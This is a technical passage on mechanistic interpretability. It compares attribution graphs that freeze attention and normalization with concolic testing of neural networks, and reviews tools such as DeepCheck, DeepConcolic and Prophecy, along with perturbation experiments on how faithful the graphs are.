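The frozen formula therefore matches the value on the studied prompt but misses about a fifth of the slope. At x = 1.2 it gives 1.06, which keeps the feature on. In the model, the weight has fallen to 0.77 and the output to 0.92, so the feature is off. The formula's preactivation is too high by about 0.13, but its activation is too high by 1.06, because the correct activation is zero.

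The condition for the feature to be on also differs between the two versions. It is x > 1.135 with the weight frozen and x > 1.278 in the model. The frozen condition is complete, since it holds for every input that turns the feature on in the model, but it isn't sound, because it also admits the inputs between 1.135 and 1.278.

The frozen slope can even have the wrong sign. If the first position's score is −x instead of x, its weight at x = 2 is 0.119, and the frozen formula has a slope of +0.119. The true slope is 0.119 − 0.210, or −0.091. Raising x slightly makes the head copy a larger value but attend to it less, and the second effect is larger, so the output falls.

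### Whether a frozen graph is a Taylor approximation

The same head can be used to test the comparison that Ameisen and colleagues draw with a Taylor approximation. A first-order Taylor approximation is the tangent line, which matches a function's value and its slope. The frozen formula for the head matches only the value, so the two differ even for small changes to the input.

| x | Model | Frozen weight | Tangent line |
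|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 1.9 | 1.653 | 1.674 | 1.653 |
| 1.2 | 0.922 | 1.057 | 0.889 |

At x = 1.9 the frozen formula is off by 0.021 and the tangent line by about 0.0003. Halving the step away from the prompt cuts the tangent line's error to about a quarter, but the frozen formula's only to about half. At x = 1.2 the tangent line also correctly puts the feature below its threshold. So the frozen formula resembles a tangent line in agreeing at one point and diverging gradually, but it is less accurate near the prompt than the comparison suggests.

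Researchers freeze because the tangent line's slope, multiplied by the input, need not equal the output. At an input of 2, the tangent line's slope gives 2.18, while the frozen slope gives 1.762, which is exactly the output. Freezing therefore lets a researcher divide an output into contributions that add up correctly. The tangent line's slope measures sensitivity, which is how the output would respond to a small change in the input. An edge in an attribution graph is a contribution, and reading it as a sensitivity is risky whenever attention could change.

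The same contrast appears in full-sized models. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the softmax weights, the normalization and part of each MLP activation function in several families of open models, up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Multiplying the resulting matrices by the prompt's embeddings reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision, while the ordinary derivative did not reproduce it. Golden used the same stop-gradient operation that attribution graphs use, but without transcoders or error terms.

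Golden adds that the frozen matrices change greatly over a short distance because the model's function is strongly curved. He considers this less of a problem for language models because prompts consist of tokens, and no two tokens are a tiny step apart. That is reasonable for the input text, but experiments that suppress a feature inside the model make small continuous changes, and the missing part of the slope affects them.

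In one trial, he took the frozen matrices that Qwen 3 8B had produced for "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the model's normal computation. The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices contain much of what the model computed about the first prompt, so applying them to another prompt can carry over the first prompt's answer.

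### Normalization

Freezing the normalization denominator causes a similar error in a simpler setting. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so normalization turns it into (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the vector to (6, 8) also doubles the root mean square, so the normalized result should stay the same. If the denominator is frozen at 3.54, the result is instead (1.70, 2.26), twice as large as it should be.

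The error from freezing the denominator depends on the direction of the change. If the vector moves sideways from (3, 4) to (2.6, 4.3), the root mean square changes by only 0.5%, so the old denominator is nearly right. For very small changes, freezing the denominator is exactly right for the part of the change at right angles to the vector and entirely wrong for the part along it. This fits what Ameisen and colleagues suspect, that the missing denominators distort the size of predicted effects more than their direction.

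Freezing the denominator also leaves out one way information can fade. If only the second entry grows, from 4 to 8, the first entry of the normalized vector falls from 0.85 to 0.50, but the frozen formula keeps it at 0.85. In many language models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, and Ameisen and colleagues saw this in their 18-layer model too. They cite a conjecture that models use this growth to make new information outweigh old. If so, the new information weakens the old through the denominator, and a graph with frozen denominators has no edge for this effect.

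A condition for normalization is simpler to state than one for attention. Each normalization step has one denominator per position, and if that denominator changes by 5%, the normalized vector computed with the frozen value is off by about 5%. A condition for attention has to cover a whole pattern of weights for every head.

### Three ways to write the attention condition

A researcher who wants a sound explanation can restrict it to prompts that produce the same attention weights as the studied prompt. Softmax weights stay the same only if the differences between the scores do, so a token that can attend to n positions contributes n − 1 equations for each head. A ten-token prompt gives 45 equations per head, or 22,500 for a model with 500 heads. Few other prompts can satisfy them all. Godefroid's sound concretization makes the same trade-off, since it removes wrong predictions but also loses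 tests. Requiring equal weights is slightly less strict than his condition, because it fixes the frozen value but not the inputs that produce it. In the small C program, fixing x² at 16 would allow x = −4, while fixing x at 4 would not.

A tolerance band covers more prompts by allowing each pattern to change a little. The resulting error in one head's output has a simple bound. Since the weights always sum to one, any weight that one position gains, others must lose, and therefore

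error ≤ (total weight moved) × (largest difference between any two copied values)

If at most 0.05 of the attention weight moves and the copied values on the new prompt lie between −2 and 4, the error is at most 0.3. If every position copies the same value, the attention pattern doesn't affect the result. The bound applies to only one head, so a small error there can still push a later feature across its threshold. Someone also has to choose the width of the band.

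*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) avoids part of this problem by setting the tolerance on the final output. The paper studies circuits in small image classifiers, holding everything outside the circuit constant. A circuit counts as robust if its output stays within a chosen distance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. To prove this, the paper joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network with shared inputs and runs a verifier on it, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs.

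Circuits that Hadad and colleagues checked only on sampled inputs were robust in 9.5 to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits that the verifier accepted at every step were robust in all cases and only slightly larger, but finding one for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. The researchers acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Their results show that agreement on sampled inputs is weak evidence of agreement on the inputs in between, even for small networks.

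The remaining option is to ignore the exact weights and require that the attention scores keep their order. For a head at position *i*, the score of position *j* is

sᵢⱼ = rᵢᵀ M rⱼ

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the normalized residual stream vectors and M is a matrix from the QK circuit. Requiring position *j* to beat position *k* gives the inequality rᵢᵀ M (rⱼ − rₖ) > 0. It looks like an ordinary branch condition, and a researcher could negate it to describe prompts on which *k* wins. It multiplies one part of the residual stream by another, however, so it is quadratic, like the x² that the linear solver couldn't handle. Writing it in terms of features requires pairs. If 88 features are active at each of two positions, one head has 7,744 pairs to consider for that single score.

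It may be enough for the winning position to stay the same, even if the order of the others changes. Five positions can have 120 orders but only five winners. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, show that for fixed keys, the winners divide the space of possible queries (the vectors computed from rᵢ) into flat-sided cells, one for each position that can win. They warn that a complete ordering divides these cells into smaller pieces, and that all the pieces of a cell have the same winner.

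An ordering of the scores covers many prompts but only loosely constrains the weights. With ten positions, the top-scoring position's weight could be anywhere from just above 0.1 to nearly 1. Requiring the top score to lead every other score by at least m narrows this range, because the top position's weight is then at least 1 / (1 + 9e⁻ᵐ). A lead of 5 guarantees a weight of at least 0.94. Between two prompts with the same top position and that lead, at most 0.06 of the total weight moves, so an ordering with a minimum lead implies a tolerance band. This works only for heads that attend sharply to one position, since a head that spreads its attention evenly has no lead.

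The table compares these choices for the head with one input. "Right" in the last column means that the frozen formula correctly predicts whether the later feature is on in the model.

| Attention condition | Inputs covered | Largest error in the weight | Feature's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight | x = 2 | 0 | Right |
| Weight within 0.05 | x from 1.59 to 2.60 | 0.05 | Right |
| Same winner | x > 0 | 0.38 | Wrong from 1.14 to 1.28 |
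| Same winner, with a lead of at least 1.5 | x ≥ 1.5 | 0.12 | Right |

Any of these conditions is easy to check on a given prompt. The researcher runs the original model once and compares all its attention weights and denominators with the stored ones. Concolic tools detect divergences the same way. Finding a new prompt that satisfies or violates a condition is much harder, because the condition is quadratic and a solution may be a vector that no token produces.

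### Five predictions

If frozen attention, frozen denominators and error terms really act like unsound concretizations, certain results should appear in experiments.

1. **A graph is exact only on its own prompt.** Changing a single word will normally change some attention weights, denominators and error terms, even if the model's answer stays the same. When researchers make small changes inside the model and let attention respond, the graph's error should grow in proportion to the change, as in the frozen column above. If the error grew only with the square of the change, the Taylor comparison would be accurate after all.

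2. **Errors grow with depth.** In the model, a wrong value in one layer affects the scores, denominators and thresholds of the next, while the graph keeps the old ones. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, make the general point with definitions borrowed from program analysis. They distinguish an explanation whose individual steps are accurate when each starts from the model's real state from one that stays accurate when it runs from the beginning. Accuracy step by step doesn't guarantee accuracy from the beginning. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and always on different inputs, the whole explanation is wrong on every input. Growth isn't inevitable, because a threshold also removes any error in a feature that stays off.

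3. **Prompts cluster by the conditions they share.** Prompts with similar active features and the same winning positions should have similar graphs, and one graph should predict the behavior of the others in its group. Black and colleagues expect nearby polytopes to have similar linear formulas, and they report that boundaries between polytopes are denser where the meaning of the input changes. The groups will have to be approximate, since exact matches should be extremely rare. Su and Liu calculate that the number of regions can grow as fast as the number of tokens raised to the power of heads per layer times layers. For ten tokens, eight heads and two layers, that is on the order of 10¹⁶. If similar graphs turned out to follow the topic of the text and not these conditions, the prediction would fail.

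4. **Recovering the attention conditions improves coverage.** Even a simple condition on the weights would flag x = 1.2 as an input where the frozen head can't be trusted. Keeping the formula σ(x) would do better and give the correct output of 0.92. Godefroid proved the equivalent for programs, where keeping the dependence on the input always does at least as well as sound concretization. If attention conditions brought no improvement for language models, the transcoders' errors would be the likelier cause of bad predictions.

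5. **Different graphs sometimes compute the same function.** Hadad and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs and six nodes, whose values the network combines with XOR (which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1). One node equals x₂, another equals x₁, and another equals x₁ XOR x₂. The first of these alone computes the network's output, x₂, but so do the other two together. The two circuits have no node in common and agree on every input. Finding different graphs for two prompts therefore doesn't prove that the model treats them differently, and researchers need to compare what the graphs compute as well as their shapes.

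### The objection that smooth networks have no paths

A skeptic could reject the comparison between concolic execution and attribution graphs. Path conditions are useful because a program's behavior divides into discrete pieces, and one formula holds throughout each piece. Softmax doesn't divide into such pieces, so a frozen formula may be exact only for the original prompt. Golden states that a language model's function is not piecewise linear. A tolerance band doesn't solve this problem, because the researcher chooses its width, and a different width would include different prompts.

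Another objection is that the feature thresholds, though real branches, belong to the transcoder rather than the original model. The original model's MLP layers often use smooth functions, and another transcoder trained on the same model would have different thresholds. On this view, a path through the local replacement model describes the transcoder more than the language model.

Su and Liu's analysis supports the partial answer that the model's weights determine the regions in which each position has the highest attention score, whatever tolerance a researcher chooses. Softmax always gives the largest weight to the position with the highest score, so the boundaries between regions are exactly where they would be if the head read from only one position. Away from those boundaries, the difference between the smooth head and one that reads from a single position shrinks exponentially as the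 highest score's lead grows. The regions have blurred edges, and requiring a minimum lead keeps an explanation away from them. Black and colleagues similarly suggest "soft" polytopes for networks with smooth activation functions.

The objection about transcoders is harder to answer, but it doesn't make the conditions useless. The claims in an attribution graph are about transcoder features, so the features' thresholds limit where those claims can hold. Only experiments on the original model can show whether its behavior changes at the same places.

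This answer fails for normalization and for heads that spread their attention widely. Neither has a dominant term that would divide inputs into natural regions, so the graph can only be said to hold within a tolerance band. The comparison with concolic execution therefore works better for prompts where more of the computation runs through sharply focused heads.

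## Working systems: concolic testing of neural networks

Researchers have computed path conditions for neural networks since 2018, first for small image classifiers made of ReLU units and later for small transformers. Most wanted to find inputs that change a classifier's answer. Their results give some idea of how useful path conditions are in practice and how hard they are to solve.

### DeepCheck: explaining one image along its path

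DeepCheck, a tool by Gopinath and colleagues that turns each ReLU into an "if" statement, is the system closest to an attribution graph. They tested it on a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images. The network had four layers of ten units after the input and was 92% accurate.

DeepCheck runs the network on one image and stores an array of 784 coefficients, one per pixel, alongside each unit's value. A unit's array is the weighted sum of the arrays that feed into it, using the same weights as the values. If the unit is off, DeepCheck sets its array to zero. At the end of the run, the array for each label's score contains the slopes of that score with respect to every pixel, computed without a solver. These slopes are exact for all images that follow the same path.

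Gopinath and colleagues treated the coefficients as an explanation and ranked the pixels by three scores: the coefficient, its absolute value, and the coefficient multiplied by the pixel's value. The product is the pixel's contribution, like an edge weight in an attribution graph. In a ReLU network, unlike a model with frozen attention, the coefficient is also the true slope.

DeepCheck then looks for one-pixel attacks, in which changing a single pixel changes the network's answer. It leaves 783 pixels at their observed values and makes the remaining one symbolic. It then uses the Z3 solver to search for a pixel value that keeps every unit on or off as before, stays within the allowed range, and gives another label the highest score. These conditions are all linear inequalities in one unknown.

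In the two-input network from the previous section, both units are on for the input (3, 1). If x₁ stays at 3, they remain on while x₂ is between 0 and 3, and the output there is y = 6 − 3x₂. If the label depends on the sign of y, the solver can return x₂ = 2.5, where the formula and the network both give −1.5. It can't return x₂ = 4, although y is negative there too, because the first unit is off. If such a search fails, this shows only that no attack exists on the original path.

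For an image of a 3, DeepCheck found one attackable pixel out of 784. Turning it black made the network classify the image as an 8. A plain scan from the top left corner took 346 tries to reach this pixel. The pixel ranked 21st by contribution, but only 169th by coefficient and 254th by absolute value. The 39 pixels with the largest contributions form 741 pairs, and 93 of these pairs gave a two-pixel attack. In 55 of the 93, neither pixel was enough by itself.

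Gopinath and colleagues repeated the one-pixel search on ten images, one for each digit. Ranking by contribution was never slower than the other rankings and needed at most 21 tries. Ten images and one tiny network are weak evidence, but they suggest that contributions can identify the inputs that decide an answer, at least where the path stays fixed.

The original and attacked images follow the same path, so one formula explains both, even though the network labels them differently. An explanation of one input can therefore hold exactly for another input that the model answers differently.

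### DeepConcolic: changing part of a pattern

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepConcolic, a tool that moves to new paths, whereas DeepCheck stays on the path it started on. DeepConcolic is designed to produce a set of test images that puts the network into many different states. The simplest measure of success is neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test turns on.

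To turn on a particular unit, DeepConcolic first picks the existing test on which that unit came closest to being on. It then writes a linear program, which finds the best solution under linear constraints. The constraints require the chosen unit to be on and every unit in earlier layers to stay on or off as it was in the original test. Later layers are unconstrained because they don't affect the chosen unit. Among the images that meet the constraints, the program finds the one closest to the original, measured by the largest change to any pixel.

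Fixing which units in the earlier layers are on makes the unit's input a linear function of the pixels, but it can also rule out every image that turns the unit on, because those images may all change some of the earlier units as well. Godefroid's sound concretization has the same drawback.

The table compares the neuron coverage of concolic testing with that of DeepXplore, an earlier tool that uses gradients to look for inputs on which several networks disagree. Sun and colleagues replaced the linear program with a general optimizer when they measured distance by the number of changed pixels.

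| Tool and setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, largest change to a pixel | 97.6% | 85.0% |
| DeepConcolic, number of pixels changed | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| DeepXplore, range over three settings | 80.8–82.7% | 77.6–83.3% |

DeepXplore finished in seconds, while Sun and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for their experiments. High coverage didn't guarantee many failures. In the linear-program setting, 13.9% of the MNIST tests and 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 tests were adversarial examples, meaning the network labeled them differently from a very similar image with a known label.

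A stricter goal in the same paper resembles a test of a single edge in an attribution graph. Given two units in neighboring layers, DeepConcolic looks for two images such that both units switch on or off from one image to the other, while every other unit in the first unit's layer stays on or off. This doesn't completely isolate the edge, because units that stay on can still change in value. Sun and colleagues tried this goal on only some of the units, and they dropped one version because the optimizer was too slow.

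Solving linear programs also became too slow for larger networks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension in which Sun's group used a gradient-based search for these networks instead. The search adjusts an image step by step until the image meets the goal, without solving a path condition.

### From one image's pattern to a general rule

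The full activation pattern of one image gives an exact formula, but few other images share the pattern. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, found that rules based on full patterns often have "tiny support", meaning that a rule may cover only the original input and a few very similar ones. They compared activation patterns to a program's path constraints and developed two ways to make the patterns more general.

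One way to cover more inputs is to remove conditions from the full pattern of on and off units, starting with the last layer. After each removal, a verifier checks whether the remaining conditions still guarantee the label, and the process ends when no more can be removed. The final rule guarantees the label but does not give a single linear formula for the scores, because units that are no longer fixed may switch on or off.

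The other method uses only the units of one layer. A decision tree learns from many examples which on/off states of those units go with which output, and the verifier then tries to prove the resulting rule. Gopinath and colleagues applied this to a network with 300 hidden units from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One rule covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs. They could prove it only after adding conditions, and that proof took less than five minutes. For some other rules, the verifier hadn't finished after 12 hours.

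Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, represented a piecewise-linear network by a finite set of affine functions. This let them compute exactly which inputs make a collision-avoidance network output each piece of advice.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the decision-tree method into a tool. On a small MNIST network, the verifier took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5, but the proof covered only the range of values seen in the examples that followed the rule. A rule for the digit 2 took 20 minutes, and the verifier ruled out only six of the nine other digits because the solver timed out on the other three.

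Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and uses a transformer to process the images. They tested the rules on new images but did not try to prove them. One rule was meant to recognize when CLIP would classify a car or truck correctly. It made no mistakes on the training images, but CLIP was correct on only 67% of the test images it selected. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, which is also about 67%. The rule was therefore no better than assuming that CLIP is always right, though Gopinath and colleagues think that these rules show potential.

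### Making attention acceptable to a solver

Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, applied the full concolic loop to transformers that classify images. Transformer code normally relies on matrix libraries that a concolic tool can't trace, so they rewrote attention as loops in plain Python. Softmax was still a problem because their solver setup doesn't support exponentials.

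Standard softmax code subtracts the largest score from all the others to keep the exponentials from becoming too large. The code finds the largest score by comparing the scores one after another, and each comparison is a branch. Hong and colleagues record these comparisons as formulas, but they replace the inputs to the exponentials with their observed values.

The tool therefore freezes the attention weights, as an attribution graph does, but it also records conditions under which the same position keeps the highest score. Freezing helps keep the formulas simple. Along a fixed path, the output of a frozen head is linear in what it copies, so the scores stay quadratic from one attention layer to the next.

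The paper's example has one head and two positions. The input at the first position is a variable v, which is 2 in the original run, and the input at the second is fixed at 1. The scores below omit a common factor.

| Reading from | Score for position 1 | Score for position 2 | Scores at v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 3(v + 1)² | 6(v + 1) | 27 and 18 |
| Position 2 | 6(v + 1) | 12 | 18 and 12 |

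Position 1 has the higher score in both rows. To change the winner in the second row only, the tool requires 12 > 6(v + 1) and keeps the condition 3(v + 1)² ≥ 6(v + 1). Together, these conditions give v ≤ −1. The solver returns v = −3, which changes the classifier's answer from class 9 to class 8.

Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, calculate the head's output for the same numbers with frozen weights. The first entry is 0.998v + 1.002 at position 1 and 0.986v + 1.014 at position 2. Evaluating these formulas at v = −3 and comparing them with the real head shows what freezing does to the prediction:

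| Output at | Frozen formula | Real head |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Position 2 | −1.94 | 2.00 |

The formula is nearly right for position 1, where the same score wins by a wide margin in both runs. For position 2 it gives the wrong sign, because the solver had to change the winner there. The tool correctly identified which comparison would change, but its formulas for everything after that comparison no longer applied.

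Hong and colleagues describe the frozen softmax as an under-approximation, meaning that the tool explores only some of the possible branches. The example shows that the formulas can also be wrong for inputs the tool does explore, which in Godefroid's terms is unsound concretization. The usual remedy works here too. The tool runs the model on v = −3, obtains the new weights, and builds its next formulas from them. It reports an attack only if the original model's answer changes.

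### Which condition to solve first

A single run produces many comparisons, and the tool has to decide which one to negate first. Hong and colleagues rank them using SHAP, a method that estimates how much a unit influenced the output by comparing its value with its values on other images. They average this influence over the units that a comparison affects and combine it with a penalty for long path conditions:

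priority = (1 − α) · log₁₀(influence) − α · log₁₀(path length + 1)

The main experiments use α = 0.6. The ranking affects only the order in which the solver receives the conditions, so a bad ranking wastes time but can't produce a false attack.

The experiment tested each of five models on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 15 minutes per image. The tool could change only one of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image. The comparison method, differential evolution, improves a set of trial changes using only the model's outputs.

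| Model | Parameters | Answers changed | With differential evolution | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 46% | 4% | 470 s |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 54% | 8% | 272 s |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 40% | 9% | 327 s |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 85% | 21% | 500 s |
| VGG16 | 15.0 million | 75% | 33% | 439 s |

ResNet18 and VGG16 are older image classifiers without attention. With the two-layer transformer, trying random values for the chosen number succeeded on only 1 to 5% of images, so the solver accounted for most of the successes. The success rates don't measure how often the frozen weights led to a wrong prediction, because they include only confirmed changes of answer.

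The evidence for ranking by influence is weaker. With a 30-minute limit on the two-layer transformer, taking conditions in the order they arose changed 56 answers out of 100, in a median of 468 seconds. The combined ranking changed 60, in a median of 230 seconds. However, ranking by path length alone also changed 60, in 239 seconds, while ranking by influence alone changed only 40. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from trying short path conditions first. The times also exclude the time spent computing the SHAP values.

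### The cost of solving, and what the units mean

The largest of these transformers has about 400,000 parameters. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smaller language models for which researchers have built attribution graphs, is about 3,100 times larger. The tool of Hong and colleagues did better on ResNet18 and VGG16 than on much smaller transformers, so parameter count isn't the only obstacle. The size of path conditions is another, because the condition for a late branch includes the conditions for all the earlier ones. Hong, Yu and colleagues used models with 8,747 and 103,795 parameters, and attention still often led to conditions larger than a gigabyte in the final layers, where the tool could stall.

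DeepCheck and the transformer tool save effort by making only one or two numbers symbolic. This works for images, where a single pixel can change independently. In a prompt, the smallest change is to replace a token, which can change all of the several thousand numbers in its embedding.

A tool needs this much computation when it has to find a new input or prove something about all inputs. Checking a given prompt against a set of conditions still takes only one run, so a researcher could attach conditions to an attribution graph even when the model is much too large for a solver.

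The conditions would also have to be about something people can understand. DeepCheck's explanations use pixels, which anyone can look at. Prophecy's rule for when CLIP is right starts with the condition that neuron 139445 is above −1.788, but the rule doesn't show what that neuron responds to. Guo and colleagues see this as a general weakness of concolic testing for neural networks. They think the on/off states of individual units are too shallow a description of what a network does, and suggest looking for descriptions closer to its meaning.

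Transcoder features are a candidate for concolic testing because their thresholds already act as branch conditions, but none of these testing systems uses them. A tool that used them would still have to check each prediction on the original model.

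## Perturbation experiments: how well a graph predicts changes on its own prompt

A concolic tool checks its prediction by running the program on a new input, but researchers can test an attribution graph on the same prompt. They alter a feature partway through the original model's run and measure the effects on later features and the output. Setting a feature's contribution to zero is called ablation, and multiplying it by another factor is called steering. If the model and its transcoder work the same way, the measured effects should match those in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues call this match *mechanistic faithfulness*.

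### Constrained patching

Cross-layer features are awkward to alter because they write to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 3's output may be partly a response to layer 2's output, so adding the feature's change at both layers can count the same effect twice. This excess can grow large over many layers.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*:

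1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose a feature, a multiplier M for its activation, and a range of layers.
3. At each layer in the range, add (M − 1) × activation × decoder vector to the stored MLP output.
4. Run the model with these MLP outputs and the stored attention patterns held fixed. Beyond the range, let the MLP layers compute their outputs as usual.

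Setting M = 0 removes the feature, and setting M = −1 reverses its effect. MLP layers inside the range cannot respond to the change. Iterative patching instead recomputes the transcoder's features inside the range. This captures more of the change's effects, but errors cascade as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes.

### Why direct edges nearly always pass

In the earlier worked example, feature s had an activation of 3 and added 3.3 to the preactivation of feature t, so the graph predicts that ablating s lowers this preactivation by 3.3. When attention is frozen and no MLP layer can respond, s can affect t only through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The edge calculation used the same routes, so the experiment largely repeats the same multiplication. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are "nearly forced" to pass this test.

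Knock-on effects are a real test of the graph. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, but C falls only if the original MLP layers respond to the change as the transcoder does.

High agreement on single edges is therefore weak evidence. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs of conversations from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity at one point instead of predicting a layer's output from its input. It tests the 40 strongest cross-layer edges in each graph, with 36,000 interventions in all. The direction of the effect matched the edge's sign in almost every case overall, and in at least 95% of cases on each graph. The correlation between edge size and effect size fell as conversations grew longer, which the paper links to higher-order effects that a linear approximation omits.

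### Results on particular prompts

In the acronym graph, reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph implied. For each group of features, Ameisen and colleagues used the layer range with the largest effect on the output, which made them more likely to find an effect.

An arithmetic prompt was a more demanding test. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59, and its graph has separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Reversing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change in both cases, but it predicted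 the new digit correctly only in the first.

### Why researchers use negative multiples

Ablation often leaves the output unchanged, so researchers set features to negative multiples of their original values. In the acronym experiment, reversing the feature that promotes an A in second place had only a minor effect on the output, but the effect became clear at −5 times the feature's original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the graph describes it correctly.

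Error terms are one possible reason. Suppose a signal contributes 10 to the output. The transcoder's features capture 7 and the error term holds the other 3. Ablating the features leaves 3, which may be enough to preserve the answer, while reversing them gives −7 + 3 = −4. Redundancy is another possible reason. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a model adopts, notes that a model can recover information removed at one token from other tokens that carry it.

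Ablating the right group of neurons can still change a model's answer. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from a model's own neurons and groups the neurons automatically. The model completed one prompt with "Austin" at 96.5% probability. Setting most groups to zero changed little, but removing the group for capital cities made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%.

Multiplying a feature's activation by a large factor takes the model far from the run the graph describes. Reversing a feature changes it twice as much as ablating it, and a multiple of −5 changes it six times as much. A JumpReLU feature can't have a negative activation, so no prompt could put the transcoder in that state. The frozen formula becomes less reliable farther from the original run, so an intervention at −5 is good evidence that a feature can push the output in the expected direction, but poor evidence that its edges have the right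 values.

### How well influence predicts the size of an effect

For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the relative change in later features. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores, which add up all the chains of edges between two features. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72. This measure compares only rankings, so it would be 1 if the effects were ranked correctly, even if all the predicted sizes were wrong. They also ignored the direction of each change, because influence scores have no sign.

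This supports using influence to decide which features to study, but it doesn't show that the graph predicts how much a feature will change. Each patch also covered only the feature's own layer and the next two, with attention frozen.

Mazur and colleagues ran a related test on the image generator FLUX.1 without freezing anything in the original model. In each of the graphs for 86 target features, they ablated the 30 most influential features one at a time and measured the effect on the other 29. The mean Spearman correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.68 for targets in the part of the model that processes the image, and 0.55 for those in the part that processes the text. Pairs of features with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effects. The graphs came from the paper's case studies, so they aren't a random sample.

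The text graphs ranked the effects less accurately than the image graphs, even though they looked more complete. Features accounted for 84% of the average text target's explained value and error terms for 3.5%, compared with 46% and 30% for image targets. A graph can therefore account for nearly all of a feature's value on one run and still predict poorly what happens when something changes.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, also left attention free, in Gemma-2-2B. They tried to make the model name Austin when the prompt asked for another state's capital. They set the original state's features to −2 times their values and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. Using features grouped by meaning made the model answer Austin for 40 of 49 states. Choosing features by their influence in the graph worked for at most 6, and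 choosing them at random worked for none.

In three of the four subject areas that Birardi and Paulo studied, intervening on random features suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the labeled ones did. A drop in the original answer is therefore weak evidence for a graph unless the researcher compares it with the drop from a similar random intervention.

### How errors grow through the layers

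Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original model. They made the same change at one token position in both and measured the resulting changes at every later layer. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

These two figures fit together. If the predicted change is r times as long as the real one and their cosine similarity is c, the error relative to the real change is

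r² − 2rc + 1

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, this gives 0.4, compared with 1 for predicting no change. On average, the local model seems to get the size of the change about right one layer later, but its direction is off by about 37 degrees.

The discrepancies compound in later layers. The direction gets worse gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues call the effect on magnitude catastrophic. For example, a prediction three times as long as the actual change, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, would have an error of 6.4, far worse than predicting no change. They suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the errors in magnitude.

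Errors therefore grow with depth in this experiment, as predicted. Changes in attention patterns can't explain the growth, because the researchers froze those patterns in the original model too. Letting them change would add another source of error, so the results probably understate how far the graph departs from the model's normal behavior.

How fast errors grow depends on the replacement. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error than cross-layer ones after one layer, but with the largest dictionaries their errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) replaces much less, since its sparse adapters only have to reproduce the difference between a base model and a version trained for reasoning. Even with an average of 0.1 active features, the next token differed from the reasoning model's only 13.6% of the time. The paper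 found no internal buildup of error beyond what appeared in the output. These tests show that replacing layers need not cause runaway errors, but they don't show that graphs predict interventions well, because they didn't perturb features.

### Whether transcoders learn the model's own mechanism

Larger transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately, but Ameisen and colleagues found that the larger transcoders' errors in magnitude compounded more severely. A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs through a different computation, and the difference may appear only under perturbation.

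*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen. The original model takes the absolute value of each input separately. When the training data repeated one point, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, the transcoder learned a feature for that whole point, though the original model has no such feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one feature can replace three.

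A simplified version of such a feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three outputs. At the repeated point, it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the original gives 0.9, 1, 1, but the feature gives 0.9 for all three. A graph built from this feature would have no error term at the repeated point, but would wrongly show each input affecting every output.

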